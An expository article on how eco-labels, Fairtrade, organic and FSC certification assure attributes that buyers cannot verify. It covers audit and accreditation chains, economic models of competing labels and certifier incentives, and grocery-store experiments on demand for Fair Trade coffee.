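# Eco-labels, fair-trade and organic certification for attributes buyers cannot verify

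## What a label certifies and who checks it

A certification label is a mark that a producer may print on goods once an outside organisation has found that the producer follows published rules. Organic seals, fair-trade marks and eco-labels on wood or fish all work this way. The rules mostly cover how the product was made, such as which pesticides a farmer sprayed, how many trees a company felled or what an importer paid a cooperative. Shoppers cannot see any of this in the finished product, yet they often pay a price premium for it, meaning more than they would pay for a similar unlabelled product. The label replaces an inspection that shoppers cannot make themselves, so its worth depends on who wrote the rules, who visits the farm and who pays for the visit.

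### What buyers can and cannot find out

Economists sort the attributes of a product by when, if ever, a buyer can check them. The basic distinction goes back to a 1970 article by the economist Phillip Nelson. He restated it in *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974), separating search attributes, which consumers can determine by inspection before buying, from experience attributes, which they learn by using the product. The style of a dress is a search attribute, while the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience attribute.

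Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the category of credence attributes, which a buyer cannot check at reasonable cost even after the purchase. Their typical example was the repair service, according to Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. A driver whose car runs again still does not know whether the mechanic replaced a part that needed replacing. The mechanic knows better than the driver what the car needs, whereas a coffee buyer may know what she wants, such as beans from an organic farm, but be unable to tell whether she got it. Research on labels deals with the coffee buyer's problem.

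Some credence attributes leave evidence in the product, so a laboratory can find a contaminant in milk even though the person drinking it cannot. Others leave none, and no test on a pork chop can show how the farmer kept the pig. *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2003), a German working paper on the credibility of certification, calls this second kind Potemkin attributes and gives organic cultivation, geographical origin and animal welfare as examples. The paper lists them as a separate class, but since the buyer cannot check either kind, it is simpler to treat them as the hardest kind of credence attribute, where even an outside expert needs access to the farm or factory. The two kinds overlap a little in practice, because a residue test can show that an organic grower sprayed, though a clean sample does not prove that the grower kept the rules.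 *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) puts how extensively an AI system was tested in the same class as Potemkin attributes, because outsiders need inside information to establish it.

Sellers of experience goods have a reason to behave well even without an inspector. Suppose a canner earns 10 cents of profit on an honest tin and can save 30 cents a tin by using worse fish. Customers who taste the difference will change brands, so cheating loses money on anyone who would have come back more than three times. Nelson regarded the choice of whether to buy again as consumers' main control over experience attributes. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analysed the same mechanism for contracts that no court enforces. They assumed that the parties rely solely on the threat of ending the relationship, which is realistic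 when quality is as hard to measure as the taste of a hamburger.

This calculation fails if the hidden attribute is how the boat caught the tuna. The customer notices nothing and comes back, the canner keeps the 30 cents on every tin, and a competitor who pays for careful fishing earns nothing extra for it. Brand names do not help much. Bonroy and Constantatos (2014) explain in *On the Economics of Labels* that brands let buyers punish a firm for quality they can observe, but a firm that vouches for its own credence attributes is only labelling itself, which is why even well-known brands seek an outside certifier. Heavy advertising can serve as a pledge when a consumer group or a rival can test the product, since exposure would destroy the investment. Jahn and colleagues argue that this danger is missing for Potemkin attributes, so the claim carries almost no risk. Journalists and former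 employees do sometimes expose a seller, but this is a much weaker threat than customers being able to taste the difference themselves.

### The certification chain

Certifiers check the production process because the attributes cannot be checked in the product itself. But Jahn and colleagues point out that consumers have little means of judging a label's criteria or the quality of the audits, so for them the label is itself a Potemkin good. Bonroy and Constantatos note that measuring the exact level of an attribute in every product would be expensive and the result hard to read, so most schemes certify only that a product reaches a threshold. A farm that barely passes gets the same label as one that goes far beyond the rules.

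A standard owner writes the rules and licenses the label. It usually leaves inspections to certifiers, which check producers against the standard and issue the certificates. An accreditation body inspects and licenses the certifiers. *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification* (Isman, 2024) describes how these parties fit together in the scheme of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which owns a widely used forestry standard.

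| Party | Task | Example under FSC | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard owner | Writes the rules, licenses the label | FSC | Certificate holders, through a fee |
| Accreditation body | Inspects and licenses certifiers | Assurance Services International | Certifiers |
| Certifier | Audits producers, issues certificates | Competing companies, some of them non-profit | The producer it audits |
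| Producer | Follows the rules | A Brazilian pulp producer | The firm that buys its pulp |
| Brand | Buys certified material, prints the label | A Finnish paper maker | The buyer in the shop |

An FSC certifier audits a forest every year, with a fuller audit at the start and every fifth year after that. It reports major violations, such as a logging plan that would not sustain the forest cover or a failure to consult an indigenous community. If it finds five or more in one audit, it must suspend the certificate. If it finds fewer, it checks after three months whether the forest manager has corrected them, and suspends the certificate if not.

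The accreditation body in turn checks the certifiers. In 2003, Jahn and colleagues described accreditation as largely a formality that involved no supervision of the certifiers' actual work, which some schemes made up for with separate monitoring. FSC supervises its certifiers more closely, through Assurance Services International, which it wholly owns. This company inspects each certifier at least once a year, by sitting in on an audit or by visiting the forest afterwards and comparing results. It can suspend a certifier worldwide or in one region, and managers of the affected forests then have six months to find another. Such inspections accompanied 3 percent of audits in Isman's data for 2015 to 2019, which cover about a third of all FSC forest certificates.

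The last column of the table shows a conflict of interest, because the certifier works on behalf of consumers but is hired by the supplier. Jahn and colleagues compare it to a financial auditor, who is hired by the management of the audited company. Most large schemes, including EU organic certification and the ISO management standards, let producers choose their certifier, so a producer can look for the most lenient one, a practice called certifier shopping. Fairtrade is a rare exception, since nearly all its producers deal with a single certifier, FLOCERT, which belongs to the standard owner. Certification fees are modest for a large forest. Isman collected 387 fee quotes from forest managers and found a median of about 7,400 dollars a year, or 39 cents a hectare. FSC's own fee came to no more than 160 dollars for a forest of median size, so nearly all of what a forest manager pays for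 certification goes to the certifier.

### One batch of coffee from farm to shelf

Inspecting a coffee farm does little to assure buyers if uncertified coffee can be mixed in on the way to the shop. Schemes therefore require a chain of custody, the records that link a labelled product back to a certified producer.

For example, a cooperative's certified members might harvest enough coffee for 10,000 kilograms of green (unroasted) beans. A clerk weighs each delivery and records it under the farmer's name, so the ledger shows if a farmer with two hectares brings in the harvest of ten. The cooperative mills the coffee and sells it to an exporter, with an invoice that states the weight, lot number and certificate number. The exporter, importer and roaster each record how much certified coffee came in and went out. Roasting drives off water. If the beans lose 16 percent of their weight, the roaster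 ends up with 8,400 kilograms, enough for 33,600 packets of 250 grams. An auditor who finds that the roaster sold 40,000 labelled packets from this lot knows that something is wrong.

So far the certified beans have stayed in their own sacks and silos. Mass balance instead allows certified and ordinary goods to mix physically, as long as certified sales do not exceed certified purchases. The roaster could tip the 10,000 kilograms into a silo with 30,000 kilograms of ordinary beans, roast the lot, and put the label on any 33,600 of the 134,400 packets. A labelled packet is one quarter certified coffee if the beans mix evenly, but it may contain none if they do not.

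When a roaster mixes certified and uncertified beans, farmers still sell as much coffee on certified terms as they would if the beans were kept separate, and the roaster saves the cost of a second silo. Mixing makes no difference to a buyer who cares about the farmer's pay, but it defeats the purpose for one who wants coffee without pesticide residues, so organic rules require separation. Fairtrade requires separation for coffee but permits mixing, under a system called mass balance, for cocoa, sugar, fruit juice and tea. FSC lets manufacturers label wood and paper products if they buy enough from certified forests.

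Whether or not certified goods are mixed with uncertified ones, much of the checking consists of examining records, and an auditor normally sees only one company's books at a time. If an exporter sells the same certified lot to two importers, both will have correct-looking paperwork, and only someone who compares the two sets will notice the double sale.

### Organic, Fairtrade and FSC

Governments write the rules for organic food. Growers' associations had run their own marks for decades before the European Community adopted its first organic regulation in 1991. The EU's current regulation was adopted in 2018 and has applied since 2022. The United States Congress passed an organic law in 1990, and national rules took full effect there in 2002. Both the EU and the US exclude synthetic fertilisers, nearly all synthetic pesticides and genetically modified crops. A farmer must follow these rules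 for two to three years, depending on the crop and the country, before selling the harvest as organic. The law also protects the word "organic", so most sellers need a certificate to use it. Public officials can do the inspections, but Jahn and colleagues found that states had increasingly left them to private certifiers and only supervised the certifiers.

Fairtrade labels certify the terms of trade. From the 1960s charities such as Oxfam sold goods from poor countries through their own shops, and customers had only the seller's word that the trade was fair. Dutch activists and Mexican coffee smallholders created the first guarantee label, Max Havelaar, in 1988 to get the smallholders' coffee into ordinary supermarkets (Harris 2021, *Social Movement Lessons from the Fair Trade Movement*). Labelling bodies in other countries followed, and in 1997 an umbrella organisation, now called Fairtrade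 International, took over the setting of standards. For most products its central rule is a minimum price plus a premium. Suppose the minimum for a pound of coffee is 1.80 dollars and the premium is 20 cents. If the market price is 1.20 dollars, the cooperative receives 2.00. If the market price is 2.50, above the minimum, it receives 2.70. The premium goes into a common fund, and the members vote on how to spend it, for example on a school or a mill. Between 1998 and 2004 the number of certified producer groups rose from 211 to 433 and yearly sales from about 29,000 to 126,000 tonnes. By the early 2020s the scheme included close to two million farmers and workers. Handicrafts, which had dominated the older trade, mostly stayed outside. Harris quotes Alex Nicholls and Charlotte Opal's explanation that craft techniques vary too much to write and audit one standard for them all.

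The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) was founded in 1993, the year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. Its members write the rules and vote on them in three equally weighted chambers, which represent environmental, social and economic interests. Ten principles apply everywhere, including obeying the law, respecting the rights of workers and indigenous peoples, and protecting forests of high conservation value. National versions of the standard add detail. Isman cites figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that FSC certified about a tenth of the world's wood production and 4 percent of its forests, an area the size of Mexico. The certified area has since shrunk because FSC suspended its trade certificates in Russia and Belarus in 2022. Forest owners who find the standard too demanding can turn to a second global scheme, the Programme for the Endorsement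 of Forest Certification (PEFC). Of the two, only FSC publishes its audit results, so researchers who study forest auditors largely have to study FSC's.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Cihon and colleagues borrow two terms from management research for the ways a certificate can go wrong. One is symbol-substance decoupling, which means that certified producers do not meet the standard. For example, a logging company may hold an FSC certificate while its crews work without the required protective clothing. This becomes more likely when the assessor visits only once, when the assessor relies on documents that the applicant supplies, or when failing an audit has little consequence for the applicant. But if tougher assessment makes the procedure too burdensome, producers who already meet the standard may decline to take part.

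Means-ends decoupling occurs when producers meet a standard but the standard does not achieve its aim. An importer may pay the full Fairtrade minimum, but if the cooperative can sell only a tenth of its harvest on those terms, its members may stay about as poor as they were. Cihon and colleagues trace such failures to rules that ignore local conditions, to rigid rules that keep producers from finding better solutions, and to what they call the waterbed effect, where reducing a problem in one place increases it in another. An example would be a timber firm that spares its certified forest and cuts harder in an uncertified one next door. More frequent audits will not help, since the auditor would find every rule obeyed. Detecting such failures requires comparing certified farms and forests with similar ones that never joined.

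## Economic models of labels for hidden attributes

Producers who hold a label have reason to follow its rules if cheating would cost them more than it saves. Economists have built mathematical models of that choice and of what happens when a second label enters the market. The models are deliberately simple, and several contradict each other, mostly because their assumptions differ about what buyers know and what the label's owner wants.

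### How costly quality disappears

George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* explained how good products can vanish from a market when only the sellers know which ones are good. In his example, used-car buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one offer what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars would rather keep them than sell at that price, so the average quality drops, the price falls, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

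Suppose five coffee growers spend $10, $12, $14, $16 and $18 per sack, and the extra money pays for soil care that buyers cannot detect in the beans. If buyers knew how much each grower spent, they would value each sack at 50 cents more than it cost to grow, and all five sales would benefit both sides. Since they cannot tell the sacks apart, they offer the average value, $14.50. The growers who spend $16 and $18 would lose money at that price, so they stop selling. The remaining sacks are worth $12.50 on average, so the grower who spends $14 stops too. The average then drops to $11.50, and the grower who spends $12 also leaves. Only the cheapest coffee stays on the market, at $10.50.

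The problem is worse here than in Akerlof's car market, because a grower can choose how much care to take, while the car owners could not change the cars they had. Even if the price stayed at 14.50, a grower who spends 14 would earn 50 cents a sack, and could earn 4.50 by spending 10 instead. With a credence attribute, no buyer would notice. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) starts from this problem. In its model, every consumer would pay more for a greener product, but without labels no firm makes any improvement because it could not collect the higher price.

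If buyers believe a label, it solves this problem, because the most careful grower can again sell at 18.50. But the label also creates a price premium that a dishonest seller can collect.

### When complying pays

The following calculation uses invented numbers. A producer earns a premium p each season from the label, and following the rules costs c. A cheat saves c, but each season an auditor catches the cheat with probability q, and the cheat then loses the label for good. The discount factor d is how much a dollar next season is worth to the producer today, so if d is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents.

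An honest producer earns p − c every season, and an endless run of such seasons is worth (p − c)/(1 − d) today. A cheat earns the full p but keeps the label for another season only with probability 1 − q, so cheating is worth p/(1 − d + dq). Complying pays when honesty is worth at least as much as cheating, which rearranges to

c ≤ p · dq / (1 − d + dq)

With a premium of 20 and a discount factor of 0.9, complying is more profitable than cheating up to a cost of about 9.5 if auditors catch 10 percent of cheats a season, and up to about 3.1 if they catch 2 percent. For a farmer whose compliance cost is 5, complying is worth 150 at either detection rate. Cheating is worth 105 at the higher rate and 169 at the lower one, so she starts cheating if detection falls from 10 to 2 percent. To keep her honest at 2 percent, the premium would have to rise to about 33.

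Many schemes, including FSC, have milder penalties than permanent loss of the label. If a producer caught cheating loses label income for only one season, the condition becomes c ≤ p · dq/(1 + dq), and far fewer producers have reason to comply.

| Chance of being caught per season | Highest cost at which complying pays, label lost for good | The same, label lost for one season |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 3.1 | 0.4 |
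| 10 percent | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| 50 percent | 16.4 | 6.2 |

The chance of being caught, q, depends on whether the auditor notices the violation and whether the certifier then reports it. If a certifier reports only half of what its auditors see, q falls by half. A producer who can choose among certifiers therefore has some control over q, and Isman found considerable differences in rigour between FSC's certifiers.

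The calculation leaves out farmers who would follow organic rules without an inspector because they believe in them. It also uses a fixed premium, although the premium may fall once somebody exposes a fraud. That fall hurts every holder of the label, including the honest ones, so a cheat risks only part of the damage the cheating may do.

Other models allow for mistakes as well as cheating. Fischer and Lyon mention one by Mason (2011), in which tests sometimes fail a green firm or pass a dirty one. In that model, a label can raise or lower welfare, depending on the cost and accuracy of certification.

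### An industry label against an NGO label

Once a label earns a premium, other organisations have a reason to start their own. Fischer and Lyon model a market where a non-governmental organisation (NGO) and an industry association can each offer one label. They assume that audits make no mistakes and that consumers understand both labels perfectly, so any harm in the model comes from competition, not from fraud or confusion.

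Firms differ in how much an environmental improvement costs them. A firm joins a label if the higher price covers the cost of meeting the standard. A stricter standard produces more improvement per member but attracts fewer members. An NGO chooses the standard that gives the largest total improvement, while an industry association chooses the one that gives the industry the largest total profit. Under fairly general conditions on how costs vary between firms, an NGO that runs the only label sets a stricter standard than an association would.

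In one example, costs are spread evenly between a low and a high value. The last column of the table shows the sum of each standard multiplied by the share of firms that meet it.

| Labels on the market | NGO standard | Firms with NGO label | Industry standard | Firms with industry label | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGO only | 9.0 | 15.6% | none | none | 1.40 |
| Industry only | none | none | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
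| Both | 9.0 | 8.4% | 1.53 | 42.3% | 1.40 |

When both labels exist, the NGO keeps its standard but loses nearly half its members. The association loosens its standard because the firms with the lowest improvement costs choose the NGO label. About 7 percent of all firms cut their improvement from 9 to roughly 1.5, while 35 percent that would have done nothing now improve by 1.5. Total improvement is therefore exactly the same as with the NGO label alone.

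These effects cancel only because costs are evenly spread across firms. In simulations of other cost patterns, a second label helps when a few specialists can improve cheaply and most firms cannot. A strict label alone would attract only the specialists, while a lenient one brings in firms that would otherwise stay out. The second label tends to do harm when most firms have similar costs, since both labels then compete for the same members. It also does harm when most firms can improve cheaply and only a few cannot, because the NGO could have signed up most of the industry without a rival.

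The outcome also depends heavily on how much more consumers will pay for a larger improvement. In one simulation, they paid well for a small improvement and little more for a large one. When the industry label arrived, the NGO's share of firms fell from 80 to 20 percent, even though the NGO loosened its standard to keep them. In every simulation where the NGO loosened its standard, the total improvement was smaller than with the NGO label alone.

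Fischer and Lyon suggest that rival labels may help a young market, where only a few specialists know how to produce cleanly, and harm a mature one, where the knowledge has spread. But in their model, industry profits are always higher with both labels than with the industry label alone, and adding an industry label to an NGO label never lowers them. The industry association therefore has a reason to introduce its own label whether or not the environment benefits. The model leaves out the NGO's option of campaigning against the rival label, as supporters of FSC did against the American timber industry's scheme.

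### Labels with several tiers

Some labels have grades, such as the Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum levels of the American LEED scheme for buildings. Grades might resolve the NGO's dilemma, because the NGO could ask a lot of the firms that can improve cheaply and a little of the rest. Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, examined this with a different model, which has low-cost and high-cost firms and consumers who differ in how much they will pay.

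If each organisation can offer only one standard, the results resemble those of the earlier paper. Competition can improve on the NGO alone, but only if the two groups' costs differ widely. If both organisations can offer two tiers, the only stable outcome is that both offer the same two, each set at the level most profitable for the firms in it. This outcome always protects the environment less than the NGO would have alone.

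The association sets its top tier at the level where low-cost firms earn the most, so these firms have no reason to accept anything stricter from the NGO. Without competition from the NGO, the association would set its bottom tier very low, so that the cheaper products compete less with the better ones. The NGO can improve on this bottom tier by offering high-cost firms a stricter one that earns them more.

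In this model, the most profitable standard for a group of firms is half of the strictest one it could meet without a loss. Suppose 100 low-cost firms could each make up to 75 units of improvement without a loss, and 100 high-cost firms could each make up to 25. An NGO without a rival could set one label at 75 and get 7,500 units from the low-cost firms. With competition, the standards settle at 37.5 for the low-cost firms and 12.5 for the high-cost firms, for a total of 5,000 units. Fischer and Lyon show that the two organisations could both do better by agreeing on standards, which would bring more improvement from the low-cost firms and higher profits for the industry.

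The result implies that competing labels should have several tiers, but most eco-labels are pass or fail. Fischer and Lyon suggest that firms' costs may differ too little to justify tiers, or that shoppers find grades confusing.

### When buyers do not know how strict a label is

Both models assume that shoppers know what each label requires. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) assumes that they do not. A shopper who sees an unfamiliar label must work out both how good the product is and how demanding the label is. A buyer who sees a low-emission label on a small hybrid car may conclude that the car is clean, but if she sees the same label on a large off-road vehicle, she may decide that the label is easy to get.

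This is called the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he would not join a club that accepted people like him. It makes a label least useful to the firms that need it most. A company with a poor reputation that has cleaned up its production gains little from a label, because putting the label on its product mainly damages the label's reputation.

In a basic example, a product's quality and the label's standard are each drawn from a scale of 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A buyer who knows the standard will on average estimate the quality of a labelled product at 0.75 and an unlabelled one at 0.25. A buyer who does not know it will estimate them at 0.67 and 0.33. The gap between the estimates is what a firm can gain from certification, and it shrinks from 0.50 to 0.33 when buyers don't know the standard, even though the audits are perfect.

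More labels make this worse. If a buyer cannot tell which labels are hard to earn and which are easy, she can conclude only that a labelled product met the easiest standard. In the same example, her estimate for a labelled product falls from 0.67 with one label in the market to 0.58 with four and 0.52 with thirty. She would guess 0.50 with no information, so with thirty labels she learns almost nothing from seeing one on a product.

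Firms may nevertheless go on paying for labels. If shoppers expect every decent product to carry one, they will assume that an unlabelled product failed even the easiest standard. With thirty labels, they would put its quality at about 0.03. Firms then buy certificates to avoid this suspicion, even though shoppers learn nothing from them. But if shoppers do not expect labels, a firm loses nothing by going without and saves the fee. Both situations can persist, and with enough labels and a moderate fee the model cannot predict which will arise.

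Harbaugh and colleagues find that firms have reasons to keep shoppers from learning how strict a label is by noticing who uses it. Firms with bad reputations want the labels that respected firms use, and respected firms want to avoid sharing a label with them. Firms therefore stop choosing the strictest label they can meet, so their choices reveal less about the labels. In this model, early members determine what everyone else thinks of a label, so it makes sense that founders of new labels often recruit reputable companies first.

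The suggested remedy is to make one label focal, so that shoppers expect every firm that can meet its standard to display it. Shoppers then hold a missing label against a product, and the existence of thirty other labels no longer matters much. The focal label does not need to be the strictest, and shoppers do not need to know its exact rules. An NGO might therefore do better to support a weaker label if that label is more likely to become focal. Just knowing how the labels rank in strictness, for instance that NGO labels tend to be stricter than industry ones, would also remove much of shoppers' confusion.

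Another option is to give shoppers better information, but its effects are uncertain. In the model in *But What Does it Mean?* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2018), shoppers can spend effort to find out which of two labels is the strict one. Each shopper who does so changes the price competition between the labelled firms, which also affects other shoppers. In some plausible cases, making the information easier to get increases total environmental damage.

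### Competition among NGOs

Heyes and Martin (2017), in *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs*, model competition in which every label belongs to an NGO, whereas in the models so far the lenient label comes from an industry association or is taken as given. Consumers care about different causes, such as rainforests or fair pay for farmers. The NGOs choose how strict to make their labels and compete for firms, each aiming to give its certification as much impact as possible.

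If the number of NGOs is fixed, competition among them pushes standards up. If new NGOs can enter with their own labels, standards fall again, because each NGO has to make its label more attractive to firms. Martin (2017), whose thesis *Essays on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* contains a version of the same model, points out that this contradicts the common belief in a race to the bottom. In many cases the model produces too many labels, each too strict.

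"Too strict" means stricter than would be best for society, counting the costs to firms and consumers along with the benefit to the cause. Martin also compares the labels with what firms would do if they could prove their good conduct without a label. NGO labels require more than firms would do in that case, but the difference disappears as the number of labels grows, which campaigners might describe as a dilution of standards.

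NGOs can also compete through the range of causes that a label covers. Heyes and Martin (2018), in *Inefficient NGO labels*, note that broad sustainability labels exist alongside very narrow ones, such as those for bird-friendly products. They find that an established NGO, even one that cares only about its cause, may narrow its label to keep rivals out, which leaves society worse off.

### Who checks the certifiers

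A certifier faces much the same temptation as a producer. It earns a fee for each certificate and saves money by issuing one without a proper inspection. Isman models this in the third chapter of her thesis and asks whether an accreditation body can prevent it.

In Isman's model, a new supplier applies for a certificate in each round, and a single certifier either inspects honestly or cheats. Buyers rarely discover fraud. Isman assumes a single certifier because honesty is most likely in that market structure. Even so, the certifier cheats if it cares too little about the future or if discovery is too unlikely. She takes this result from Strausz (2005), who found that under some conditions a certifier stays honest only if it charges a higher fee than an ordinary monopolist would, because a certifier with a thin profit margin has little to lose.

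Accreditation has two opposite effects on a certifier's incentive to cheat. To show that it is competent, the certifier must spend part of the cost of honest inspection whether or not it cheats, so it saves less by cheating. But it must also pay the accreditation body, which reduces its future profits and therefore how much it would lose if it lost its business.

The compliance condition above can show both effects. Suppose a certifier earns 20 a round, an honest inspection costs 5, and buyers discover fraud with a probability of 2 percent. The certifier cheats because the 5 it saves is more than the limit of 3.1. Now suppose an accreditation body charges a fee of 2 and makes the certifier spend 3 of the 5 even if it cheats. Cheating then saves only 2, while a cheating certifier still has 15 a round to lose, which puts the limit at about 2.3, so the certifier does better by being honest.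 If the fee were 5, it would have only 12 a round to lose, the limit would fall to about 1.8, and it would cheat again. More thorough accreditation costs more, so beyond some point extra rigour encourages cheating.

Accreditation can help only if certifiers have a reason to seek it, either because it is compulsory or because buyers know enough to insist on it. An importer who buys in bulk may well insist. Few shoppers have heard of accreditation bodies, so labels aimed at them need a standard owner or a government that makes accreditation compulsory.

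Whether accreditation bodies can safely seek profit also depends on what buyers know. If buyers can judge the quality of accreditation, a profit-maximising body reduces fraud in every case where a body that serves the public could. If buyers trust any accreditation, it does not always do so, because it can sell accreditation that involves little checking. Isman concludes that accreditation bodies should not maximise profit. The European Union and China allow only a state-appointed accreditation body, while the United States allows private ones.

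Isman compares Uruguay, whose national accreditation body gained international recognition in 2011, with Nicaragua, whose accreditation body had no such recognition. The share of certified companies in Uruguay then rose relative to Nicaragua. This is consistent with the idea that recognised accreditation makes certificates more valuable, but two countries are too few to establish the cause. The comparison also concerns how many companies sought certificates, not how honest the certificates were.

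Competition between certifiers might keep them honest without an accreditation body. Bouvard (2018) and a co-author studied certifiers that care about their reputation for accuracy. A very accurate certifier attracts good sellers but may drive away bad ones, who also pay fees, so a certifier without competitors may prefer to be less accurate. A second certifier helps if each seller can use only one, but makes the problem worse if sellers can collect certificates from several. This mechanism probably has little effect on organic or forest labels, because shoppers see the label on the package but do not know which certifier certified the product.

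### Why the models disagree about competition

The table sets out what the models assume about competition and what follows from it.

| Model | Who competes | What buyers know | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Lyon, one standard each | An NGO and an industry association | How strict each label is | The industry label loosens in all simulations, the NGO label tightens or loosens |
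| Fischer and Lyon, several tiers | An NGO and an industry association | How strict each tier is | Less protection than with the NGO alone |
| Harbaugh and colleagues | Labels with fixed standards | Not how strict each label is | Each label tells buyers less |
| Heyes and Martin | NGOs with different causes | How strict each label is | Stricter labels if the number of NGOs is fixed, looser ones as more enter |
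| Bouvard and co-author | Certifiers | Each certifier's reputation | More accurate if sellers can use only one certifier, less accurate if they can use several |

The aims of the label's owner explain much of the disagreement. An industry association gains when the standard suits its members, so it tends to add a lenient label when it enters. NGOs that want impact can raise each other's standards, at least until newcomers arrive. Profit-seeking owners would be worse than either. Harbaugh and colleagues cite Lizzeri (1999), where a profit-maximising certifier often sets the lowest possible standard, because nearly every firm can meet it and will pay to avoid looking like the worst. Fischer and Lyon argue that this does not describe eco-labels, because NGO certifiers are usually close to bankruptcy and industry-sponsored certifiers serve the firms they certify.

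The effect of a second label can depend on what buyers know. In a model by Ben Youssef and Abderrazak (2009), which Fischer and Lyon describe, two firms each use their own label. The second label always improves environmental protection if consumers know which label is stricter, but reduces it if they don't. Supermarket shoppers are closer to the second case, while a paper mill that buys pulp by the tonne buys enough to justify reading the standards.

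Fischer and Lyon mostly compare total environmental improvement, whereas Heyes and Martin also count the costs to firms and consumers. A fall in standards could therefore be a loss by one measure and a gain by the other. Fischer and Lyon acknowledge that some competition may be worth having even where it harms the environment, because it raises profits.

Theory alone cannot settle which model fits a given market, because that depends on how much producers' costs differ, how much more consumers will pay for a stricter standard, and how many of them can tell the labels apart. Fischer and Lyon think their predictions can be tested, but only with a large database of labels and the changes firms made to earn them. Their two models, like that of Harbaugh and colleagues, assume that every labelled firm meets its standard, so they cannot show whether a strict label with weak audits does more good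 than a lenient label with thorough ones. Answering that question would require knowing the quantities in the compliance condition, beginning with the premium.

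## Shop and laboratory experiments on what buyers pay

Shop prices are a poor guide to how much buyers value a label. Labelled coffee may cost more because it tastes better, and retailers choose which coffees to stock and what to charge. In an experiment, researchers change the label or the price themselves and keep everything else the same. Michael Hiscox, a political scientist at Harvard, ran four such experiments with different co-authors, and the most careful one was on Fair Trade coffee.

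### Fair Trade coffee in 26 grocery stores

For *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira worked with a large American grocery chain in 26 of its New England stores in 2008 and 2009. Customers filled bags with roasted coffee beans from self-service bins. Two of the coffees were Fair Trade certified, a French Roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99. The chain charged no more for them than for similar uncertified coffees.

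In the first test, half the stores displayed a two-inch Fair Trade label on the two bins. The other half displayed a placebo label of the same size and colour, which carried only the coffee supplier's brand name. Any new sticker may raise sales, so a comparison with a bare bin could have exaggerated the effect of the words "Fair Trade". The brand name was already on each bin's description card, so the placebo gave shoppers no new information. The researchers also removed every other mention of Fair Trade from the bins.

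The researchers paired stores with similar sales and neighbourhoods. In each pair, one store, chosen at random, displayed the Fair Trade label for four weeks and then the placebo label for four, while the other did the reverse. They could therefore compare each store with itself, and a cold week that made everyone drink more coffee affected both labels equally.

Sales of the two coffees were about 10 percent higher under the Fair Trade label (about 8 percent for the French Roast and 13 percent for the blend). Some of this increase came from shoppers switching from a darker, uncertified French Roast, whose sales fell by about 9 percent. Total sales of coffee from the bins rose by only 1.6 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the label moved shoppers from one bin to another is stronger than the evidence that it increased total coffee sales.

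Sales rose by 15 percent from the weeks before in the stores that began with the Fair Trade label and hardly changed in those that began with the placebo, which suggests that the gap did not arise because the placebo put shoppers off. If anything, the experiment understates the label's effect, because regular customers may have remembered which coffees were Fair Trade after the label came down.

### A dollar more per pound

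In the second test, the researchers raised the price of both coffees by a dollar, again for four weeks in each store. All the bins now carried a Fair Trade label. At the higher price, the label read "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" and at the usual price, "Support Fair Trade!".

Sales of the French Roast held steady after this 8 percent price rise, with an estimated gain of 2 percent. Sales of the blend fell by 30 percent after its price rose by 9 percent. The table applies these changes to the average weekly sales of one store.

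| | French Roast | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds sold at the usual price | 17.2 | 9.1 |
| Revenue at the usual price | $206 | $100 |
| Pounds sold at a dollar more | 17.6 | 6.35 |
| Revenue at a dollar more | $229 | $76 |
| Change in revenue | +11% | −24% |

The gain on one coffee and the loss on the other nearly cancel, so their combined revenue stays at about $305. Profit also depends on what the store spends on coffee, which falls when it sells less. Nearly all the extra revenue on the French Roast is profit. On the blend, profit would have risen only if the store normally earned less than about $2.30 a pound.

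The French Roast result is much less certain than the blend result. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from a 13 percent fall in volume to an 18 percent rise, so revenue may have fallen by 6 percent or risen by more than a quarter. For the blend, even the favourable end of the interval implies a clear loss of revenue.

Hainmueller and colleagues conclude that French Roast buyers were willing to pay for Fair Trade and that buyers of the blend were not. Their evidence is how sales had responded to the chain's ordinary promotions, which carried no message about Fair Trade. A 1 percent price change normally moved sales of any of these coffees by about 4 percent in the opposite direction. At that rate, the extra dollar should have reduced French Roast sales by about a third. Sales of the blend fell roughly as much as any coffee's would have, so the message about a fair price seems to have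 made no difference to its buyers.

This comparison has a weakness, because promotions are price cuts. A sale can attract people who rarely buy a coffee, while a price rise may not drive away those who always do. The researchers never raised a price without the Fair Trade message, so they could not rule out that French Roast drinkers were simply attached to their coffee or took the higher price as a sign of quality. Unlike the French Roast, the blend was one of only two bulk coffees at $10.99, so the price rise may have removed its main attraction. Sales of the other $10.99 coffee, a Colombian, rose by about 16 percent, though this estimate is imprecise.

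The stores were in fairly prosperous areas, and the chain was known for supporting organic farming and social causes. In a short survey of about 450 shoppers there, 90 percent knew what the Fair Trade label stood for, while market surveys of the time found that 23 to 39 percent of Americans recognised it. The label would probably have had less effect on shoppers who did not know it. Within the sample, though, buyers' reactions to the price did not differ consistently between stores in richer and poorer areas.

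### Auctions, candles and linen suits

The other three experiments involved different goods and kinds of shoppers. Hiscox, Broukhim and Litwin, in another paper called *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, auctioned coffee on eBay between 2007 and 2009. Hiscox and Smyth, in *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, put signs beside candles and towels in ABC Carpet and Home, an expensive Manhattan store, in 2005. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015), in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?*, tested signs about working conditions in 111 Banana Republic clothing outlets in 2010.

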